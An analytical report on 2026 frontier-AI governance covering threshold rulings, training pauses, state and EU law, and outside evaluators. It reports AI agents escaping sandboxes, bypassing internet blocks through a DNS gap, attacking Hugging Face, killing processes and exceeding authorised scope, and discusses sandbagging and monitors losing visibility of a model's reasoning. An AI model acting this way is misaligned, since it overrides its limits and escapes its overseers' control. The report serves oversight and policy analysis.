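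The safeguards did burden the product. OpenAI warned that they could wrongly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might be able to approve a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would end.

There is some doubt about who will make such decisions in future. In a November blog post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its board. The phrasing could just be loose, or it could mean that review has become optional.

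### Astra in biology and AI research

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra had crossed its thresholds in biology and self-improvement. For the High threshold in biology, it compared Astra's performance with four reference levels, most of which were based on human experts' scores.

| Test | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
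| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, but the third only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This scoring is the opposite of weak elicitation because it assumes the model could have correctly answered every question it refused. OpenAI ruled that Astra should have the High safeguards as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might later change that decision.

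OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them new, to assess whether Astra had Critical ability in biology, which would have meant halting development. It set preliminary cutoffs for the new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a cutoff was difficult. Astra came closest on the older test, in which a model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will assemble. It scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was much further from the cutoffs on the other three tests.

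These results support the ruling, but a model that can underperform without detection could also score below a threshold on purpose. To address this, OpenAI's framework calls for tests that overcome such behaviour, or else a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. For the Critical tests, OpenAI used a version of Astra that it had trained to help with nearly everything, which removes refusals but not deliberate failure. OpenAI saw Astra hide its ability mostly when instructed to, so there is little reason to think that Astra did so in these tests. Still, on a protein test that OpenAI was retiring, Astra scored zero, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A loss of ability seems unlikely, so the test or the elicitation was probably at fault.

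In self-improvement, OpenAI ruled that Astra was below even its High threshold, which it defines as being as useful as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. The test closest to that definition used 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 32 of them (78%), and OpenAI judged that result too low. People outside OpenAI cannot easily tell whether an assistant that fixes about three-quarters of such bugs is as useful as a mid-career engineer.

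### Rulings that a model is out of scope

A developer can avoid ruling on a model if its rules don't cover that model. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under the label "experimental". The public could use it within days, but Google did not publish an account of its safety testing for about three weeks. The company said it had tested the model and that it published such accounts with full releases. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul, which Google denied.

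The experimental label mattered because Google disclosed in its fuller June report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark for help with cyberattacks, though not the Critical Capability Level itself. An experimental release exposes people to the same model as any other release. If rulings are published so that outsiders can check them before a model spreads, Google was wrong to decide when to publish based on whether the release was experimental.

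OpenAI made a similar argument when it released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a better case than Google on the substance. It later pointed out that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, a more capable model that it released with a system card two days after GPT-4.1, and it published some of GPT-4.1's safety results in May. GPT-4.1 was probably far from any threshold, but OpenAI asked people to accept that without the evidence it normally provides.

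Version 2 of OpenAI's framework came out the day after GPT-4.1. It covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risks. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. This scope is broader than "frontier" because it includes major agents that OpenAI uses only internally, cheaper copies with an unexpected jump in ability, and old models released in new ways. It is still somewhat circular, because whether Marlow's model Heron has a plausible chance of crossing a threshold depends on what Heron can do, and Marlow decides that before running the tests that measure it.

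The term "deployment" is also unclear when a model is used inside a company. OpenAI's rule on "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber capability doesn't specify how many employees or tasks count as large-scale. For Astra, OpenAI avoided having to decide this by applying its controls to every internal use of the model with tools.

### Does the burden of crossing explain the rulings?

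In five of the ten main rulings, the developer was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold and applied safeguards. In the other five, it proceeded as though the model was below the threshold.

| Ruling | Doubt went towards | What crossing would add |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons, May 2025 | Safeguards | ASL-3, ready on the day |
| ChatGPT agent, biology High, July 2025 | Safeguards | Protections prepared in advance |
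| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber High, February 2026 | Safeguards | Protections largely ready, with some in dispute |
| Claude Opus 4.6, entry-level research, February 2026 | Proceeding | A written case that Anthropic largely supplied anyway |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons, June 2026 | Proceeding | Existing protections on more uses |
| Claude, doubled pace of progress, September 2026 | Proceeding | Security research, more logs and reviews; delay only under certain conditions |
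| Astra, cyber Critical, August–September 2026 | Safeguards | Partial halt, heavy monitoring, restricted access |
| Astra, biology High, September 2026 | Safeguards | Nothing new |
| Astra, biology Critical, September 2026 | Proceeding | A halt until OpenAI had a Critical standard |
| Astra, self-improvement High, September 2026 | Proceeding | Security that OpenAI already needed for other reasons |

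Anthropic made one of the five cautious rulings and three of the others, while OpenAI made the other four cautious rulings and two of the rest. These counts are not enough to rank the companies, because the list leaves out many routine rulings and treats a close call like Opus 4.6's the same as a fairly comfortable one like Astra's in biology.

If developers ruled according to how much crossing a threshold would require of them, they would add safeguards when that was easy and find the model below the threshold when it was hard. Five of the ten rulings fit this prediction: those on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, and both biology rulings on Astra. In three others, OpenAI ruled that Astra had crossed the hacking threshold despite the heavy burden, and Opus 4.6 and Astra's self-improvement ability were found below the threshold although crossing it would have required little. The burden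 in the remaining two is too unclear to classify. Five out of eight is weak support, since coin tosses would match the prediction at least that often 36% of the time.

Even in the five cases that fit the explanation, cause and effect may be reversed. OpenAI's High safeguards in biology were easy to switch on in July 2025 because it had spent months preparing them, and it prepared them because it expected to cross the threshold. Its readiness would then be the result of an honest forecast, with a lighter burden as a side effect.

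The kind of evidence probably matters too. An exploit either gives the attacker control of a computer or it doesn't, so once Astra had broken into a current browser, OpenAI would have struggled to dismiss the result. No comparable demonstration exists for whether a model can replace a world-leading biologist or double the pace of research. On those questions Anthropic relied on surveys, trends and definitions, and until November it ruled each time that Claude was below the threshold.

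Leniency about Astra was also riskier than usual, because another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier and a second incident involving a model that OpenAI had cleared would have been very damaging. Still, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

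After OpenAI accepted that Astra was dangerous, it had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and this was the decision with the most money at stake. It had doubts but decided in favour of release, despite weaker monitoring and unfinished testing. The other cautious rulings also ended in releases, and three of those releases came on the day of the announcement. A developer can therefore be quite strict about whether a model has crossed a threshold without giving up a release, if it expects to be satisfied with its own safeguards soon afterwards.

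## When developers have paused, and what made them stop

In August 2026 OpenAI halted part of its work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. This is the only one of the ten pauses and delays below that a published capability threshold clearly required. OpenAI and Anthropic usually stopped because a model had misbehaved or because they wanted more time for safeguards.

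| When in 2026 | What stopped | Trigger | Did a published threshold require it? | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Their usefulness for cyberattacks | No | Stronger safeguards against misuse |
| Before 20 July | Internal access to an OpenAI model trained for long tasks | Misbehaviour that earlier tests had missed | No | New tests and safeguards |
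| July | OpenAI research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | No | Separate checks on each workload |
| July or August, for two weeks | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The same attack, plus early evidence about Astra | Not clearly | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
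| From July, for several weeks | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Apparently, break-ins by Claude models during tests | No | None found |
| From 7 August | Astra work below a new security standard, and Astra's release | OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability | Yes | Each workload meets the standard; safeguards are sufficient for release |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Arguably, since the run was for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements in place |
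| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | An agent got around a block on internet access | Not clearly | A confirmed fix and further security tests |
| Reported on 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not clearly | None found |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | No | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

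### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of the company's pauses. OpenAI withdrew access to a model trained for long-running tasks after its own staff tried it out and found new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught. In one case, according to IT Brief New Zealand, the model came across some stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and safeguards, then restored limited access.

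OpenAI also had a chance to stop before the attack on Hugging Face. By 4 July, agents in its cybersecurity tests had found ways to reach the internet, shared them on an improvised message board and caused a server outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked one route to extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server. It then resumed the tests, and the attack came about a week after the warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

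After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited and secure way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this second pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and gave no start date.

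The halt to Astra work on 7 August was different because, according to Axios, OpenAI's framework called for it. Its article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The claim is true only of development, since Anthropic had already held back the release of its Mythos-class models for similar reasons.

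OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first and continued smaller-scale training while its largest planned run was on hold. It did not give a figure for the cost of its new security standards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before announcing its firm ruling that Astra was Critical.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was not supposed to have live internet access found a gap in the company's filtering of DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

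OpenAI's training pause after an agent bypassed internet restrictions was an early test of its new rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to either show that a serious alert is false or pause the run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and that staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which is about five times the limit if the rule applied to this alert.

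OpenAI responded much more strictly once it understood what had happened. It abandoned the model for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It explained that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption was false, which is a good reason to stop regardless of the model's measured capability.

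OpenAI resumed this work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* appears to count the 11 days from the affected run on 20 September, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter. OpenAI did not announce the end of the pause until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the work was still on hold for another 22 days.

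During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

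OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions concerns about the model "going rogue". The launch had been only weeks away, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the decision, but OpenAI could still sell the original Astra.

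### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay was about four months, for its Mythos-class models. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to the blog Tech Trenches. The blog also says that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. Holding back a general release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will.

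In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, Axios reported, the company said that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Then, in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic paused only some of its training environments, but someone who had read only the first would have thought it was carrying on as usual.

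In the delay Amodei described on 30 November, Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

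Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to a footnote reported in Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Profile also reports that Anthropic is meanwhile moving more than 100 people to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and building isolated computing environments to protect its model weights. It has already dealt with more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

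Anthropic estimates that time horizons double about every four months. As a rough guide, if a developer made no progress while its rivals kept to that trend, the rivals' time horizons would grow by about 6% in 11 days, 27% in six weeks and 100% in four months. Anthropic is still making progress, so the November delay should put it behind by less than 27%, a real loss but one it could probably make up.

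Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei presents this as an experiment and wants a law to require a longer wait. The rule slows Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model made research 10% faster than the old one, the company would lose about a day and a half of progress during a 14-day wait. The rule also exempts alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and that nobody has said who will check which jobs used the new model.

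The last of the November measures delays the general release of some newer models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Other launches went ahead during the autumn, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### What outsiders could see

Tech Trenches makes the more basic complaint that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for the delayed pretraining. Suppose Marlow announces that it has moved a training run from November to January. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had made a sacrifice or its data centre was late, because the announcement would be the same in both cases and they wouldn't see the run start either.

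The blog nevertheless accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is some reassurance that the delay happened, but outsiders could not tell from the filing how much of it was voluntary.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, and Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost. But the filing had disclosed a delay before the shares began trading, so the price probably already reflected it. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as the blog notes.

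Delayed releases are easier to check than delayed training. Anyone could see that Mythos-class models were not on general sale in May. Outsiders had to rely on what OpenAI chose to announce about its training pauses, and the company announced the two-week pause after it ended.

### Do voluntary pauses make commitments unnecessary?

Most of the ten pauses happened without a binding promise, so perhaps developers don't need one. Anthropic's pretraining delay is good evidence for this view, since the company was in a close race, no incident prompted the delay, and its policy didn't require it. Anthropic had also delayed the first Claude model, which it finished training in the summer of 2022, before any developer had published a framework. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei held the model back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about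 three months later, and TIME estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

A list of pauses leaves out the occasions when a developer should have stopped and didn't. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests after the warning of 5 July is one of the few such cases known to outsiders, and only because an attack followed. If Marlow pauses four times and carries on through six equally serious warnings, the public record may show only the four pauses.

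The July case doesn't straightforwardly support capability thresholds, though, because OpenAI had underestimated the model. A promise to stop all similar tests whenever an agent gained unauthorised internet access would have been more useful. Even then, OpenAI would have had to act promptly, and it did not promptly stop the affected run in September.

A published commitment also lets outsiders check a developer's conduct against it during a pause. In August, they could compare OpenAI's partial halt of Astra with the wording of its framework. Anthropic's pretraining delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, so outsiders have no comparable text for judging an early restart.

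Anthropic's six-week training delay in November also weakens its February argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the company did not wait for its rivals. A delay that short may avoid the danger Anthropic had described, which supports the case for promising a short pause instead of none.

### Do developers stop only after harm, or when it is cheap?

A more cynical interpretation is that developers stop only after something has gone wrong. That fits OpenAI's first two pauses after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's summer halts, all of which followed break-ins at other organisations. The withdrawal of the long-running model, the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed misbehaviour that is not known to have done serious damage to outsiders.

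Mythos, Astra and the pretraining delay don't fit the pattern, because in each case the developer acted before the model had caused any known harm. Astra is the least clear of the three, because OpenAI halted work on it less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run had both causes, so it doesn't support one explanation over the other.

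The claim that developers pause only when they have little to lose by it is harder to test. Under the inequality for Marlow, a company that cares only about money and reputation completes a pause only if it can bear the losses, so in hindsight the losses from every completed pause will look small. The claim can be shown to be wrong only if someone says beforehand what would count as a large loss. A reasonable test would be an open-ended pause that lasted several months while a close rival released a better model.

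None of the ten clearly meets that test. The Mythos delay was long, but by Amodei's account Anthropic began it with a lead of several months. OpenAI's training pauses lasted weeks, and it released Astra less than four weeks after halting part of the work. When that halt began, The Next Web doubted in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that it would hold under commercial pressure, but the halt ended too soon to show whether it would. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra could become the best counterexample if it lasts, since OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks and faced a new rival product.

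The developers also stopped future work more readily than current business. None of the ten cases involved withdrawing a product that customers were already using. Withdrawing one would lose revenue immediately, whereas a delay in training may not affect sales for months, and the developer can hope to catch up before then.

### Amodei's case against a general pause

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Axios had noticed a similar distinction in August, when the leading companies had all adopted the milder word "pacing" and neither OpenAI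 nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

His first reason applies to a pause that leaves some countries out. It is much weaker against a pause that every major developer joins and can verify, though nobody has shown how to arrange one. His second reason is strongest against a permanent stop, because a six-month pause would only delay the benefits of AI by roughly six months. Some people who might have been saved by an earlier medical advance could still die because of that delay, so the length of the pause matters a great deal.

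Mowshowitz accepts that a pause by American companies alone would raise the problem of China, but thinks the United States has enough of a lead to manage it. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If the answer is no, competition isn't Amodei's real objection, and he would have to defend the other two reasons on their own.

The dispute about safety is the hardest to settle. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why. Mowshowitz also doubts that Amodei would realise in time that he was wrong and then stop. Amodei's promise has no capability threshold, deadline or outside judge, so Anthropic could keep developing more powerful models indefinitely without breaking it, as long as its leaders remained confident.

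## What laws, auditors and outside evaluators can check

Outsiders can check whether a developer followed its own procedure, whether it correctly judged if a model had reached a threshold, and how much risk the model actually poses. A developer can pass one check and fail another. For example, Marlow could run every test in its framework, publish every report on time and still wrongly conclude that Heron is below a threshold because the tests were weak. Most existing laws and audits check whether developers followed their procedures.

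### Laws in the United States and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to give these frameworks legal force. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

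The law doesn't specify where a threshold should lie or what should happen when a model reaches it, so a developer could comply even if its framework never requires a pause. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a dishonest ruling on a model. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and most disputed rulings would probably qualify for this exemption.

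New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the part of the bill that addressed the risk itself. Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315.

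The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own frameworks say. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its signatories define the levels of risk they would accept, leave a safety margin and promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it and explain every change to their frameworks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

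| Law | In force | Maximum penalty | What officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Procedure, and rulings that are materially false or misleading |
| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Mostly procedure |
| AI Act, European Union | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Procedure, rulings and risk |

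The European Commission can test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its staff would face the same measurement problems as the developer, but they would not be selling the model.

The American fines are too small to change Marlow's decision about a pause. In the earlier example, its reputation alone gave it reason to honour a pause of up to 3.6 months. A $1 million fine would extend that limit by less than three hours. If Marlow earned $20 billion a year, the largest European fine would be $600 million, which would extend the limit to almost 5.8 months, still short of the eight months its engineers need.

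SB 53 may have more effect by making discovery more likely than by imposing fines. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns internally. Raising Marlow's chance of discovery from 0.8 to 0.9 would add almost two weeks to the pause it would honour, far more than the fine adds.

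### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required to stop a model from deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. If the group was right, OpenAI also broke SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

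OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it wrote that it intended the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, but it had no definitive test and relied on indirect measures. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

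The critics had the better argument about the text. The framework ties the safeguards to the cyber rating and to large-scale internal use, so OpenAI's explanation added a condition to the text. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode had backed SB 53, said the passage didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because its predecessor had already done very well on tests of long autonomous tasks.

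OpenAI may still have been right that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. If so, it could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, which SB 53 allows. The law therefore gives developers a reason to reinterpret their rules openly, by amending them, but it doesn't stop them from weakening those rules.

The California attorney general, the only official who can enforce these penalties, would not say whether his office was investigating. No public finding or penalty is known. Even a finding against OpenAI would have established only that it had not followed its procedure, because neither side had shown how dangerous the model was.

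### A separate document for the law

Anthropic avoided this kind of exposure by publishing a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic says it addresses the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks". Its transparency page presents the two documents side by side.

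The split has a respectable reason. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, provided a frontier model contributed in certain ways. The voluntary policy now concentrates on existential threats and comparable disasters. The binding compliance framework is broader in scope, since it also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which has its own threshold in the current voluntary policy.

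But the split also gives Anthropic more freedom over everything it leaves in the voluntary document. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 by changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to the framework they publish under the law. Anthropic explained the change anyway, but the next company to drop a commitment this way might not. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

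OpenAI published its own document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. The timing doesn't prove that the complaint prompted it, since OpenAI had other reasons, including the European code. Still, two of the leading developers now keep their most ambitious promises outside the text written for the law, as one would expect if legal force discouraged such promises. Without SB 53, though, those developers would have had no binding text.

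The voluntary document still carries some legal risk after the split. If Marlow publicly claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it was not, California could treat the claim as a misleading statement about how Marlow manages catastrophic risk.

### Scores for keeping promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises the companies had made to the US government in 2023. They divided each promise into specific actions and looked for public evidence that a company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

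The study measures what companies disclose, so those zeros don't necessarily mean that the weights were unprotected. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as a company with no security. Disclosure is still a reasonable place to start, since outsiders can't rely on a promise if they can't tell whether the company is keeping it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the texts of twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for good risk management. The scores range from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other frameworks would still score only 52%. A low score means that a company promised little or was vague, so a company could keep every promise it made and still score low.

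The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies more broadly. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower.

An overall grade can also hide the most important failure. If Marlow fully kept seven of its eight promises but broke its pause commitment, it would still score 87.5%. These studies rely mostly on public documents, so they can check procedure and disclosure but not whether a company judged a particular model correctly.

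### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check a developer's ruling only if they see what the developer saw. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring in "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same pledge. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work.

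Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but publishing a damning report could still put its business with Anthropic at risk.

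METR has fewer conflicts of interest because it does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

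The other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, used by SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Highest, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level |

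SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The chapter covers rulings that depended heavily on how a threshold was worded. Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing its findings, but says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic then became more open in the talks. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions, but it can still withhold some of the evidence. The headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), which says the company won't be able to silence the evaluators, is therefore true only of their conclusions.

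METR's work on automated research raised the same problem, though McCandlish said in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that this work began earlier and is separate from the embedded programme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but some of Anthropic's redactions to the supporting evidence were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

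METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers which parts of the argument rest on evidence they can't check. Without METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, readers couldn't tell a heavily edited report from a complete one.

Mowshowitz praises the original pledge but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. The missing architecture could matter if, for example, a change to Heron's design let it reason without writing its thoughts down, leaving Marlow's monitors with nothing to read. Evaluators who can't see the design might learn of this only if an employee told them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff privately.

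Outside review is the voluntary check that comes closest to examining both a developer's threshold rulings and the risk its models pose. METR reached its own view on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the automated-research threshold, and separately judged how likely they were to cause a catastrophe. But it warned in 2025 that its review methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Evaluators also have no power to stop a release, and Anthropic chooses them.

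### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and assign a board committee to oversee the results.

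Under the accord, the auditor checks only whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If Marlow intends to monitor a tenth of Heron's work and does so, the auditor can report that the system operates as intended. The accord leaves the company to decide whether a tenth is enough. None of the four layers involves a capability threshold or a pause.

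The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord's main contribution may be including Meta and xAI, which had promised less outside scrutiny than Anthropic and OpenAI.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers in 2026, can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised an independent audit that never took place, the commission could bring a case without an AI law.

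### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Under American law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false statement or a misleading omission in the registration documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the amount by which the shares fell below the offering price, less any part of the fall that the company can show had other causes.

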